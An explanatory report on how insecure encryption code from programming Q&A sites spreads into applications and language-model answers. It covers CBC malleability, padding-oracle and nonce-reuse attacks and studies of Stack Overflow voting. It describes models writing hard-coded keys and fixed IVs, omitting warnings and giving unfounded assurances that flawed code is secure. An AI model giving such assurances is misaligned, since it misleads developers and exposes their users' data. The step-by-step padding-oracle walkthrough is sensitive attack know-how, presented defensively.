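# Insecure cryptographic advice from programming Q&A sites in language model answers

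## Encryption advice, programming forums and language models

Programmers who need to encrypt something usually call a library rather than work out the method themselves, and they look up how to call it. For years they used question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow; now they often use a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that writes text and code on request. Many popular answers on the Q&A sites contain encryption code that is out of date or wrong for the job. Language models are trained on text from these sites, can search them, and receive code that users have copied from them. Do the models' answers repeat the forums' flaws, and do they describe flawed code as secure?

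Suppose a developer is writing a Java application that sends customers' details to a company server, and asks a model how to encrypt them first. The model replies with a short program that uses AES, the standard encryption algorithm, in a mode called CBC, with the key written into the program as text. When the developer runs it, the program turns readable text into gibberish, and the matching decryption routine recovers the text. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar fragment from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The mode came from the request, which specified CBC, but the program held both the key and a second value, the IV, as constants in its source code.

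The developer's program has the same two constants, and both are faults. Anyone with a copy of the application can read the key out of it, and the IV, which should be fresh for every message, never changes. The server also cannot detect whether someone altered the data in transit. Testing doesn't reveal these problems, because the obvious test only checks that decryption undoes encryption. Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *CIPHER* about code from language models in general. Such code often compiles and passes its tests even though a fixed IV, a hard-coded key or a missing integrity check voids the protection. The usual term is cryptographic misuse, which means using a cryptographic library in a way that runs but loses the protection the library is meant to provide.

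### Secrecy and the detection of tampering

Encryption should prevent an attacker who sees the encrypted message (the ciphertext) from learning anything about the original (the plaintext) beyond its approximate length. Cryptographers require this even when the attacker already knows or can choose parts of the plaintext.

Encryption of data sent to a server should also let the receiver detect tampering. A bank that receives an encrypted payment order wants to be sure that nobody has changed the amount at least as much as it wants the order kept secret.

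An attacker who cannot read an encrypted message may still be able to change it without turning it into rubbish or being detected. Mouha and Dworkin (2023), in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a survey for the US standards institute NIST, remark on the many posts in online forums that claim otherwise. Jeff Atwood, who co-founded Stack Overflow, learned about the problem from his own code. In *Why Isn’t My Encryption... Encrypting?*, a post on his blog Coding Horror, he described sending encrypted login data to users' browsers in a mode that let an attacker swap pieces of the ciphertext without detection. He wrote that he had not realised such a mode was even available.

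### Ciphers, modes and keys

AES is a block cipher. It uses a secret key of 128, 192 or 256 bits to scramble a block of exactly 128 bits (16 bytes) into another 128 bits. Anyone with the same key can reverse the step.

Few messages are exactly 16 bytes long, so a program needs a rule for applying the cipher again and again. That rule is the mode, or in the definition from NIST's *Block Cipher Modes* (2017), "a method that uses a block cipher to provide an information service". Which service depends on the mode. ECB, the simplest, encrypts every block separately. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the plaintext blocks and E_K is the cipher with key K, the ciphertext blocks are

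Cᵢ = E_K(Pᵢ)

and equal plaintext blocks give equal ciphertext blocks, in plain view of anyone watching. CBC, short for cipher block chaining, mixes each plaintext block with the ciphertext block before it:

Cᵢ = E_K(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁), with C₀ = IV

The sign ⊕ means comparing two blocks bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. CBC hides repeated blocks, but NIST lists both ECB and CBC as confidentiality modes, meaning that they provide only secrecy. NIST lists GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) under authenticated encryption because it hides the message and also produces a short tag that lets the receiver detect any change. ECB and CBC need a separate check to detect tampering.

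The first block has no predecessor, so CBC uses an IV (initialization vector) in its place to make equal messages encrypt differently. In the developer's program the IV is constant, so two messages that open with the same 16 bytes have the same P₁ ⊕ IV and therefore the same first ciphertext block, which an eavesdropper can see. Beginners sometimes mistake the IV for a second key, but a program normally sends it along with the ciphertext. CBC requires the IV to be unpredictable, a condition in NIST's specification that CryptoSys' *Block Cipher Modes and Initialization Vectors* quotes for users of its library. GCM instead requires that the IV, commonly called a nonce, never repeat under the same key.

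CBC can be safe when combined with a message authentication code, or MAC, which is a short tag that the sender computes from the IV and the ciphertext with a secret key. The receiver computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two differ. An attacker without the key cannot produce the right tag for an altered message. Under CERT's rule for Java programmers, *MSC61-J. Do not use insecure or weak cryptographic algorithms*, the sender computes the MAC after encrypting and the receiver verifies it before decrypting, because verifying it afterwards can allow an attack that recovers plaintext without the key. Mouha and Dworkin advise against using CBC, or any of the other confidentiality modes, without such a mechanism.

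An encryption key should consist of random bits, but people prefer passwords, so a key derivation function is used to turn a password into a key. The function is deliberately slow. It repeats a calculation many thousands of times, and an attacker who is guessing passwords must do the same for each guess. It also mixes in a salt, a random value that stops the attacker from preparing one table of guesses to use against everybody. GPT-4's fragment instead used a key of sixteen typed characters. Sixteen characters fill 128 bits, which is a valid length for an AES key, but sixteen lower-case letters and digits allow only about 2⁸³ of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys. An attacker would not need to search through them, though, because the key is written in the program. A key derivation function would not fix that, since a password in the source code is as easy to read as a key.

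Java developers can set the cipher, the mode and the padding in one string, such as "AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding". Padding is the filler that brings the last block up to 16 bytes. "AES/GCM/NoPadding" selects authenticated encryption. A developer who writes just "AES" gets ECB, the least secure of the three options, even though the string looks the most harmless. Mousavi and colleagues point out that ECB is the default in Java's standard cryptographic library.

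### Questions, votes and the accepted mark

On Stack Overflow, one user posts a question, often with code that does not work, and other users post answers. Readers vote each answer up or down, and its score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. The person who asked may also mark one answer as accepted.

The coloured tick on an accepted answer means less than it appears to. According to Stack Overflow's help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, it "simply means that the author received an answer that worked for them personally". Microsoft has the same rule on its own Q&A site and warns that the accepted answer is not always the best one. "It worked for me" is decent evidence for most programming questions but poor evidence for encryption, because a program with flawed encryption still works.

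The mark can also become outdated. The asker can move or remove it at any time, but Stack Overflow acknowledges that some askers never return to accept an answer, and others leave the mark in place after a better answer arrives. Accepting an answer earns its author 15 points of reputation, the site's running score for each user, and earns the asker 2. Most sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, also put the accepted answer at the top of the page, but Stack Overflow is an exception, according to Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about itself.

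A reader who spots a security flaw in an answer can point it out in a comment below, but this doesn't change the answer itself. The author or another user can also edit the answer, even years later, and it keeps its votes and tick. A high score may therefore come mostly from votes for an earlier version of the code. In other cases, the old code may still be there, with a warning against using it in the comments. A developer who copies the code without reading the comments misses the warning, as does software that collects only the text of answers.

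### From the forum page to the model's answer

During pretraining, a program uses an enormous quantity of text to adjust a language model's internal numbers, or weights, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Mousavi and colleagues note that ChatGPT's training text included code as well as prose, and that the code came from repositories containing both secure and insecure programs. Pretraining itself doesn't mark a fixed IV as a mistake. If programs that encrypt in CBC mode usually define a constant key, a constant key is the better prediction. It is harder to establish whether a given flaw came from forum pages in particular, because the same lines also appear in GitHub projects and tutorials.

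The model is then tuned: people or other models compare answers to the same request, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Much of a model's manner comes from this stage, including how readily it adds a warning and how confident it sounds. Tuning could make its security advice better or worse, depending on who rates the answers. A rater who knows cryptography will mark down CBC without a MAC, but one who only runs the code can miss the flaw, as can a forum user who accepts an answer because it works.

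Pretraining also has an end date. The GPT-4 that Mousavi and colleagues tested in September 2023 had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, so a 2022 correction to a forum answer could not have reached it through training. Retrieval can provide newer information by searching for documents relevant to the user's question and adding them to the model's input before it answers. The search may return the library's current documentation or a fifteen-year-old answer with a thousand votes.

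Insecure forum code can also reach the model through the user's prompt. Developers paste in code and ask the model to repair or extend it, and code copied from a forum may already contain a flaw. Carry-over occurs when that flaw reappears in the answer. It matters in practice, but it isn't evidence of what the model learned in training, because a model that had never seen a forum page could still repeat a constant IV from the developer's code.

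### Insecure code, missing warnings and unfounded assurances

The developer's model can fail in more than one way, and each can happen without the others, so they need separate names.

The developer in the opening case asked for encryption and got a program that does not protect the data. Researchers measure insecure code by checking programs against a list of security rules and counting each breach as a violation. These lists differ, sometimes on the point at issue in her case. *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection* (Firouzi, Ghafari and Ebrahimi, 2024) used CryptoAPI-Bench, a collection of Java test programs. The collection has cases for ECB but none for CBC between a client and a server, and one of its "corrected" programs fixes ECB by switching to CBC. Manolov and colleagues' rules for CIPHER, a test of Python code, count encryption without authentication as a vulnerability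 unless the request assigns authentication to another part of the system. With a random key and a fresh IV, the developer's program would satisfy the first set of rules but break the second. A study's percentage of insecure programs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it counted as insecure.

Models can also fail to warn developers about flaws in their existing code. Suppose a developer pastes in her program and asks why decryption stops with a padding error. The model finds and fixes the cause but does not mention the insecure key and IV or the missing MAC. She cannot ask about flaws she does not know exist, and the model had the flawed code in its input. One could still defend the answer because it fixes the error she asked about without lecturing her. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examines whether models warn people whose Stack Overflow questions contain insecure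 code.

An unfounded assurance is a statement that code or a method is secure when it is not secure for the stated use. AES is sound, and so is CBC with an unpredictable IV and a properly verified MAC. But a program can use AES without these protections, so "this uses AES, a strong industry standard" may be true of the cipher and badly misleading about the program. When Firouzi and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess client-server code from an accepted Stack Overflow answer, it kept suggesting CBC, which on its own does not let the server detect that a message has changed.

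If a model doesn't mention a flaw, a developer who has doubts may still ask a colleague, but an assurance that the code is secure gives her a reason to stop checking. Missing warnings and false assurances also need different tests from the one for insecure code, since a model may write AES-GCM when asked for new code and still approve a pasted program that uses CBC, or it may produce a hard-coded key with a clear note to replace it before use.

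## Why CBC encryption without authentication is unsafe

To decrypt a CBC message, the receiver runs each ciphertext block through the cipher's inverse, D_K, and XORs the result with the ciphertext block before it (XOR is the usual name for the ⊕ operation):

Pᵢ = D_K(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁, with C₀ = IV

CBC decryption computes each plaintext block as Pᵢ = D_K(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁. Only someone with the key can compute the first term, but the second is a ciphertext block that arrived over the network. If an attacker flips one of its bits in transit, the same bit flips in Pᵢ. Such a mode is usually called malleable, which in NIST's *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A* (2022) means that changes to the ciphertext can cause predictable changes in the plaintext.

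### Changing a message without the key

Suppose an application sends payment orders to a server, and the first block of one order begins "amount=100". Counting from 0, the digit 1 is byte 7. Computers store the character 1 as the byte 0x31 and the character 9 as 0x39 (the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number), and the two differ in a single bit:

0x31 ⊕ 0x08 = 0x39

The first plaintext block is D_K(C₁) ⊕ IV, so the attacker changes only byte 7 of the IV, XORing it with 0x08. The server then decrypts the order as "amount=900" instead of "amount=100". Nothing is garbled, because the IV does not pass through the cipher. The attacker must know or guess the original digit, which is easy if they placed the order.

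The developer's program from the opening example happens to prevent this change. Its IV is constant, so if the server already has it, the IV is never sent over the network. If she follows only half of the usual advice and sends a fresh random IV with each message, messages that begin the same way no longer produce ciphertext that begins the same way. But anyone on the network can then edit the first block, so she also needs a MAC.

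Changing a later block damages the block before it. To edit block 5, the attacker alters C₄, which turns the plaintext of block 4 into random bytes. A program may still accept the message if block 4 falls inside a comment field, for example, though cryptographers once assumed that receivers would notice the damage. An ordinary checksum doesn't solve the problem. Version 1.5 of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, relied on one. Mouha and Dworkin recount that an attack defeated it, and that a patch meant to detect the attack could let intruders run their own code. They also cite a proof by the cryptographer Charanjit Jutla that CBC can't be protected by any check that, like a checksum, adds a fixed amount of data to the plaintext.

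Tampering can do more harm than altering an amount. NIST's announcement mentions work by Fujita and colleagues, who modified CBC-encrypted program files so that the decrypted files could run code chosen by an attacker.

### Reading a message through padding errors

An attacker who can alter ciphertext can sometimes decrypt it too. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed how to decrypt messages using any server that reveals whether a message's padding is valid. Cryptographers call such a server a padding oracle.

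Under the common padding rule, a message that falls n bytes short of a full block gets n extra bytes, each with the value n. A valid message therefore ends in 01, 02 02, 03 03 03, and so on. After decryption, the receiver checks the padding and removes it.

Suppose an attacker has captured a ciphertext block C and wants its plaintext. The attacker sends the server a forged message containing a block R of the attacker's choice followed by C. The server computes A ⊕ R, where A = D_K(C), and checks the padding. The attacker doesn't know A, but it is the same in every attempt.

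1. The attacker fills R with random bytes and tries different values for its last byte until the server stops reporting a padding error. The decrypted block now most likely ends in 01, in which case the last byte of A is the last byte of R ⊕ 01.
2. The block could also end in 02 02 or a longer valid padding. To rule this out, the attacker changes the second-to-last byte of R and sends the message again. If the padding is still valid, the ending was 01.
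3. The attacker XORs the last byte of A with the last byte of the ciphertext block that originally came before C. By the decryption formula, the result is the last byte of the secret plaintext.
4. The attacker sets the last byte of R so that the decrypted block ends in 02, then tries values for the second-to-last byte until the server accepts the padding 02 02. This gives the second-to-last byte of A.
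5. The attacker goes on to 03 03 03 and the longer paddings until all sixteen bytes are known.

For example, suppose the server accepts the padding when the last byte of R is 0x5C. The last byte of A is then 0x5C ⊕ 0x01 = 0x5D. If the original preceding block ended in 0x3A, the plaintext byte is 0x5D ⊕ 0x3A = 0x67, the letter g.

Each byte takes at most 256 guesses and about 128 on average, so a 16-byte block takes at most 4,096 and about 2,048 on average. A ten-block message takes about 20,000 requests, which is less than four minutes at 100 requests a second. The attacker never learns the key, and a longer key would not make the attack harder.

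The attack requires a server that decrypts whatever it receives and reveals whether the padding was valid. Vaudenay thought the attack was not very practical against TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, because a padding error ended the session. WTLS, the version for early mobile phones, sent its padding warnings unencrypted and often let the session continue.

Microsoft's web application framework, ASP.NET, returned different errors for valid and invalid padding, a vulnerability listed as MS10-070. Hiding the error message is not enough, according to Microsoft's *Timing vulnerabilities with CBC-mode symmetric decryption using padding*, because an attacker can measure differences of less than 0.1 milliseconds in a remote server's response time.

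Programmers have found these timing differences hard to remove. After the Lucky13 attack exploited them in TLS in 2013, a fix in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, introduced a new padding oracle, which Cloudflare later analysed. In 2025, *Padding oracle through timing of cipher error reporting*, an advisory for users of the Julia programming language, described another padding oracle in the Mbed TLS library. Specialists have made this mistake repeatedly, so a developer who copies a short piece of code from a forum is unlikely to avoid it.

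### Authenticating the ciphertext

The MAC in TLS 1.0 didn't stop the padding attack. The sender computed the MAC over the plaintext, then added the padding and encrypted everything. The receiver therefore had to decrypt the message and check and remove the padding before it could verify the MAC, and by then the padding check might already have revealed whether the padding was valid.

Encrypt-then-MAC, the order in CERT's rule, lets the receiver check the tag before it decrypts anything. The sender computes the tag with a second key, K₂:

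T = MAC(K₂, IV ‖ C₁ ‖ … ‖ C_N)

The sign ‖ means placing one piece of data after another. In the payment example, the altered IV no longer matches the tag, and the attacker cannot compute a new tag without K₂, so the server rejects the order. The server also rejects all the forged messages in the padding attack without decrypting them, so its reply carries no information about their padding.

Vaudenay wrote that he first considered authentication "an overkill" for this problem. He changed his mind after the cryptographer David Wagner found an attack on a simpler fix, which put an unkeyed hash inside the encrypted message. In the same year, *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (Black and Urtubia, 2002) followed up his work by arguing for authenticated encryption in general.

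Developers who add the MAC by hand can still get it wrong. If the tag covers the ciphertext but not the IV, an attacker can still turn 100 into 900. A simple comparison of the two tags is also unsafe. It stops at the first byte that differs, so an attacker can tell from its running time how many leading bytes of a guess are right, and find the correct tag one byte at a time. Mouha and Dworkin cite Jenkins, a widely used tool for building software, as having this flaw. Microsoft's sample code avoids both problems by computing the tag over the IV as well as the ciphertext and comparing tags in constant time. It also derives separate encryption and MAC keys from one master key.

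GCM combines encryption and authentication in one operation, and the developer supplies only one key. If the tag is wrong, a correct implementation returns an error instead of the plaintext. GCM is usually the better choice for new code because it leaves the developer fewer steps to get wrong.

### GCM with a repeated nonce

GCM has a weakness of its own, and it affects exactly the kind of program that forum answers tend to contain. For each block, GCM encrypts a counter that starts from the nonce, and XORs the result with the plaintext:

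Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E_K(nonce, i)

The second term depends only on the key, the nonce and the block's position. If a program encrypts two messages, P and P′, with the same key and nonce, that term is identical for both, and it cancels out when an attacker XORs the two ciphertexts:

Cᵢ ⊕ C′ᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ P′ᵢ

If GCM encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, an attacker who knows one message can read the other, up to the length of the known one. The attacker can also recover the key that GCM uses for its authentication tags, as Mouha and Dworkin note, and use it to forge messages that the receiver will accept.

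Suppose the developer hears that CBC is insecure and switches her program to GCM, but keeps the constant IV as the nonce. With CBC, an eavesdropper could see when two messages began with the same blocks. With GCM, he can work out whole messages from one known message, and the tags don't prove that a message is authentic. A reviewer who only looks for the word "GCM" would approve the change, even though it makes her data less secret.

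The fix is to generate a new nonce for every message and send it with the ciphertext. With random 96-bit nonces, the chance of any repeat among four billion messages under one key is about one in eight billion. This is safe enough for most applications, as long as the program generates a new nonce each time.

### Where CBC alone is tolerable or required

CBC protects secrecy against an attacker who can only read. Mouha and Dworkin quote a security proof for CBC with random IVs. Even if the attacker chooses some of the plaintexts, their advantage over guessing is at most their advantage against the block cipher plus σ²/2¹²⁸, where σ is the number of blocks encrypted under the key. For 16 tebibytes of data, the second term is about one in 280 trillion. But the proof doesn't cover an attacker who sends altered messages to a server.

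That limit is acceptable in some settings. If someone encrypts a backup, stores the disk offline and worries only about theft, CBC with a good key and a random IV keeps the contents secret, because the thief has no server to test altered ciphertexts against. The protection fails if the thief can put back an altered disk and the owner restores from it.

Disk encryption often omits authentication because each encrypted sector must fit in the space of the original, which leaves no room for an authentication tag. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, used CBC for years before Microsoft made a mode called XTS the default in Windows 10. XTS does not authenticate data either, and NIST still approves it for storage devices in a draft standard that was open for comment until October 2026. Android encrypts file names with a variant of CBC. The engineers who chose these designs knew they were giving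 up authentication, and an attacker usually needs access to the device to exploit its absence.

Other programs use CBC because an older format requires it. Many secure e-mail systems use the CMS format, and Microsoft lists CMS messages as vulnerable when they are encrypted with CBC and not authenticated. It also warns about XML Encryption. A company that exchanges such messages with hundreds of partners cannot change the format alone. Microsoft suggests stopgaps, such as making every reply take longer than the slowest possible decryption, or watching for a flood of invalid messages. It admits that a patient attacker can avoid detection by spreading the requests out.

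None of these exceptions fits the developer with her Java application. She controls both the application and the server, so she can choose the format. She may not need her own encryption, since Microsoft's first recommendation is to send confidential data over TLS. If she adds CBC encryption inside the TLS connection, TLS won't necessarily protect it, because the attacker may be a user of the application with a valid connection.

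### Current advice from NIST and software vendors

NIST has moved slowly and has not withdrawn CBC. After its 2022 proposal, NIST (2023) decided to revise the standard that defines ECB and CBC. It plans to restrict ECB to a few approved uses and to add guidance on authentication "where feasible". In the 2023 draft of their survey, Mouha and Dworkin advised against deprecating CBC yet, because some widespread applications lack a more secure alternative among NIST's approved modes. NIST (2024) published the final survey in September.

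The alternative, a family of techniques called accordions that NIST proposed in June 2025, is still in development. An accordion processes a message as one wide block, so a change anywhere scrambles all of it. NIST has said it will consider deprecating the old modes once it approves such a technique. As of November 2025, *Block Cipher Techniques*, NIST's list of its decisions on modes, showed no revised standard for CBC. A forum user who writes that "NIST approves CBC" is therefore right, but the approval covers only secrecy.

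The NIST draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) proposes retiring ECB as a way to keep data secret. NIST is also revising GCM and plans to clarify its rules for IVs and drop tags shorter than 96 bits, which are easier to guess. In 2026, NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* also proposed a version of GCM that works on 256-bit blocks.

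Microsoft considers it "no longer safe" to decrypt padded CBC data without first checking the ciphertext's integrity, except in very specific circumstances. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, tells makers of mobile apps to prefer authenticated modes. TLS 1.3 removed every mode without built-in authentication.

Software defaults have lagged behind this advice. Both of the Windows encryption interfaces that Microsoft discusses use CBC by default. Pulse Security's *Dotnet’s default AES mode is vulnerable to padding oracle attacks* reports that .NET, Microsoft's main development platform, has the same default and that the official code examples hardly mentioned the danger. A developer could follow Microsoft's examples and write code that Microsoft calls unsafe, so it is hard to blame forum users alone for repeating it.

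### Other common faults

ECB encrypts equal blocks identically, so if a form encrypts each "yes" or "no" in its own block, an eavesdropper can see which answers are the same. An attacker can also swap or replace blocks without damaging their neighbours. NIST cites the US vulnerability database's entry for the video-calling service Zoom as an example of a severe weakness caused by ECB.

A fixed IV causes some of the same problems in CBC. An attacker who can get the program to encrypt chosen text can also test guesses about the first block of a secret message. If the guess's ciphertext begins with the same block as the secret message's ciphertext, the guess was right. Some programs use the key as the IV, which is worse because an attacker who can choose plaintexts can then recover the key.

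If the key is hard-coded, the choice of mode hardly matters. Anyone who extracts the key from the application can decrypt every user's data. GCM doesn't help, because the same person can produce valid tags. Replacing the key means updating every copy of the program, and anyone who recorded earlier messages can still decrypt them with the old key.

Code that turns a password into a key often applies a fast hash function such as SHA-256 once. The output looks random and has the right length, but an attacker can guess passwords as fast as the hash runs. Stored passwords have the same problem. *Hashing and verifying passwords*, a guide from the makers of the JavaScript runtime Deno, rejects a plain SHA-256 hash as too fast for them and instead uses PBKDF2, a key derivation function that repeats a keyed hash a chosen number of times.

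### How sound advice ages

The right number of iterations changes because it depends on the speed of the attacker's hardware. The internet standard of September 2000 recommended 1,000, according to SandboxAQ's *Password-based Key Derivation*, and OWASP recommended 10,000 in 2015. By May 2023 OWASP recommended 600,000, according to AQtive Guard's *Password based key derivation*, and Deno's guide uses the same number.

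The effect is easy to work out for a weak password of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion of these. Suppose an attacker's machine can do a billion hashes or PBKDF2 iterations a second:

| Method | Iterations | Time to try every password |
|---|---:|---:|
| One plain hash | 1 | 3.5 minutes |
| PBKDF2, advice of 2000 | 1,000 | 2.4 days |
| PBKDF2, advice of 2015 | 10,000 | 24 days |
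| PBKDF2, advice of 2023 | 600,000 | 4 years |

The same machine would have been far out of reach for most attackers in 2000, so a forum answer that recommended 1,000 iterations was good advice then. It became bad advice without anyone making a mistake, and the code still runs exactly as it did.

Current sources also give different counts. AQtive Guard gives NIST's minimum as 10,000, one sixtieth of OWASP's figure. NIST has decided to revise its 2010 guidance on password-based keys. AQtive Guard also describes Argon2, a newer family of functions, as the modern choice. Developers can't just raise the count in an existing program, because a different count produces a different key and the old data would no longer decrypt. The program has to record which count it used for each item.

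Advice about authentication has also become outdated. The guidance for XML Encryption was to sign a message before encrypting it. Microsoft says experts considered this appropriate at the time, but now recommends encrypting first and then signing because of padding attacks.

The algorithms themselves can also weaken. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers working with an AI model had found a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the standard one. The attack did not affect systems in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public.

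## How flawed answers win and keep approval on Q&A sites

Java programmers who ask Stack Overflow for help with encryption usually include their code, and most of that code is already flawed. To count the flaws, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024), in *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, searched the site's public data as of March 2023 for the line in which a Java program chooses its cipher. They found 3,426 posts, each made up of a question and its accepted answer, if there was one. About half of the questions (1,723) had an accepted answer.

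### What the posts contain

Two reviewers separately checked 400 of these posts against 13 security rules, and a third person settled their disagreements. Firouzi and Ghafari took 40% of the posts from 2020 or later, 30% from the highest scorers and 30% at random, so the sample leans towards posts that developers are likely to see. The code in 327 posts (82%) broke at least one rule. Of these flawed posts, 209 had an accepted answer, but only 17 had one that fixed a flaw or warned about it, even though a single sentence of warning would have counted.

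The researchers then wrote search patterns for the flaws they had seen and ran them over all 3,426 posts. They checked doubtful matches by hand, since a constant called "password" may have nothing to do with encryption. They found 5,305 violations in 3,174 of the posts (92%).

| Violation | 400 posts read by hand | All 3,426 posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| CBC mode | 164 | 1,551 |
| ECB mode | 127 | 1,477 |
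| Constant key | 100 | 738 |
| Weak or outdated cipher | 34 | 629 |
| Constant IV | 48 | 314 |
| Weak method of making a key | 33 | 270 |
| Hard-coded password | 25 | 182 |
| Constant salt | 20 | 111 |
| Other | 8 | 33 |

The largest entry, CBC mode, is also the most debatable. A forum snippet rarely shows whether the data will cross a network, so Firouzi and Ghafari counted every use of CBC as a risk. Their search looked only for the name of the mode, so it would also count a program that uses CBC with a sound MAC. Without CBC, the total drops from 5,305 to 3,754.

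Firouzi and Ghafari also counted flaws in the hand-read sample more leniently, leaving out CBC and constants that a post's author may have meant as placeholders, such as a salt of "1234". They still found 197 flaws in 180 of the 400 posts, or 45%. Placeholders are still risky, because they had almost no warnings next to them, and Firouzi and Ghafari expect novices to copy the constant or replace it with another constant.

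The rules are lenient on other points. They set the minimum for a key derivation function at 1,000 iterations, as recommended in the year 2000, and only 21 posts fell below it. With a current minimum, many more posts would almost certainly fall short.

Most of the violations were already in the questions, so the 92% figure does not mean that 92% of the answers are bad. Accepted answers introduced 266 new violations, 5% of the total, in 234 posts, or about one in seven of the posts with an accepted answer. The more common failing was to solve the problem the asker had raised but leave the insecure code around it unchanged. Asking about security didn't help much. Of the 17 posts in the sample that asked about it directly, two got an accepted answer without a violation, and in two others the accepted answer added a new one.

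### Votes, acceptance and reputation

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) tested whether the site's voting separates good answers from bad ones, using answers about Java security from 2008 to 2017. They extracted 25,855 snippets that appeared to use a security library, used a tool to find near-duplicates, and labelled by hand the snippets that occurred at least twice. Of the 1,429 relevant answers this produced, 644 (45%) contained insecure code. The 45% therefore applies to code that people on the site repeat, which gets more views than the rest.

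Answers about TLS connections were the worst in the sample, with 355 of 505 (70%) insecure, many because the code accepted any server's certificate. Among answers about symmetric encryption, such as AES, 46% were insecure.

| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views of the page | 18,713 | 36,580 |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 |
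| Share that the asker accepted | 38% | 37% |

A few very popular answers can produce a gap in average scores like this one. When Chen and colleagues compared the two groups by rank instead, they found no significant difference (p = 0.97). For symmetric encryption alone, the averages were 7 and 5, again with no significant difference. Voters therefore didn't prefer insecure code, but they also failed to mark it down, which is a problem for anyone who uses the score as a guide. The difference in views was statistically significant but very small in a similar rank-based comparison.

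Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. According to Jallow and Bugiel (2025) in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Hong and colleagues got a similar result for C, C++ and Android code. Their tool flagged 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others.

Reputation is a slightly better guide than Chen and colleagues allow. They stress that 71 of 208 answers by "trusted users", those with at least 20,000 points, were insecure. That is 34%, while their figures imply 47% for everyone else. A one-in-three risk is still too high to justify copying encryption code unread. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these users earned their points on other subjects. Firouzi and Ghafari looked at badges, which Stack Overflow awards for activity in a particular subject, and found 199 violations in 158 posts where holders of a cryptography badge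 had contributed the accepted answer. A badge clearly doesn't guarantee secure advice, but the error rate can't be calculated without a count of the same people's sound answers.

Chen and colleagues did not count AES in CBC mode as insecure for encrypting data. One of their examples of secure code uses CFB, which, like CBC, provides only secrecy. Some of their 785 "secure" answers would therefore also fail the standard that NIST's survey recommends.

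### How a flawed answer wins

Suppose the developer with the Java application has encryption working in CBC mode, but decryption stops with the error "Parameters missing", which Java raises when the program doesn't supply the IV. She posts her code and gets two replies. One adds a line that sets the IV to the same sixteen bytes on both sides. The other explains how to send a random IV and a MAC with each message.

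Both replies would get rid of the error. She can try the first in a minute, but the second means changing the server too, and if she splits the message in the wrong place she gets a new error. She accepts the first because it worked for her, which is a correct use of the mark as the site defines it.

A constant IV, a missing MAC and a key in the source code don't produce an error message, so nothing prompts the programmer to go back. Java's error messages are a poor guide even to ordinary bugs. In Firouzi and Ghafari's sample, 61 posts reported an error about bad padding, but padding was the cause in only 19. The rest came from text encoding, keys, IVs and a couple of other causes. A programmer who can't tell what is wrong will try things until the message goes away. Switching to ECB can remove the error when the IV is the cause, because ECB doesn't use one.

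Sometimes the person answering has little choice but to repeat a flaw. In 59 of the 400 posts, the asker wanted Java code to work with a program in another language, such as PHP or Node.js. If that program already uses ECB, code that uses GCM would be more secure but wouldn't work with it. A helpful answer has to use ECB too, and a good one includes a warning that ECB is insecure.

Other programmers search for the same error, find the page, try the code and vote for what worked. An answer from 2011 has had many more years to collect these votes than a better one from 2020, and Chen and colleagues offer age as one reason for the high average score of insecure answers. They also note that a user needed 15 points to vote a post up and 125 to vote it down. Newcomers could therefore endorse an answer well before they could vote against one.

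Users earned 10 points for each upvote on an answer, which made it attractive to post the same code again. Chen and colleagues found 109 users who reused a snippet for several questions, and 49 of them repeated insecure code. They examined 103 such pairs of answers, and in 46 the repeated code did not directly answer the question. One Android specialist with 17,700 points posted nine insecure snippets. The researchers found no sign that this person or anyone else meant to mislead.

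The repetition matters because developers treat agreement as confirmation. In a survey by Bai and colleagues, described below, some participants said they look for several solutions to a problem and compare them. But in Chen and colleagues' sample, groups of near-identical insecure snippets averaged 3.8 members, compared with 3.0 for secure ones, so a developer who finds the same code in four answers may have found four copies of one snippet.

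Users do object to flawed answers, often in a comment or a later answer. In 2011 someone asked for a fast and simple way to encrypt a string in Java, and accepted an answer that used DES, a cipher from the 1970s whose keys are far too short. Several people pointed out the weakness in comments, and in 2013 another user posted a secure answer. The worst case that Chen and colleagues describe is a group of 32 near-identical answers that disable certificate checking. One included a warning not to use the code in production, six had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 had neither. Askers had accepted 13 of the 32.

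### From the forum into applications

For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer and colleagues trained a classifier on snippets they had labelled as secure or insecure, then looked for matching code in Android apps from Google's store. They found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. Chen and colleagues report that 196,403 apps had insecure snippets, and that attackers had stolen passwords and credit card numbers from several well-known apps that contained such code.

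According to Firouzi and Ghafari's summary, only about 30% of the snippets the classifier examined were insecure, so the insecure ones turned up in far more apps than their share of the forum would suggest. This could happen even if developers don't seek them out, since an app can contain several snippets and a few widely copied ones could account for most of the total.

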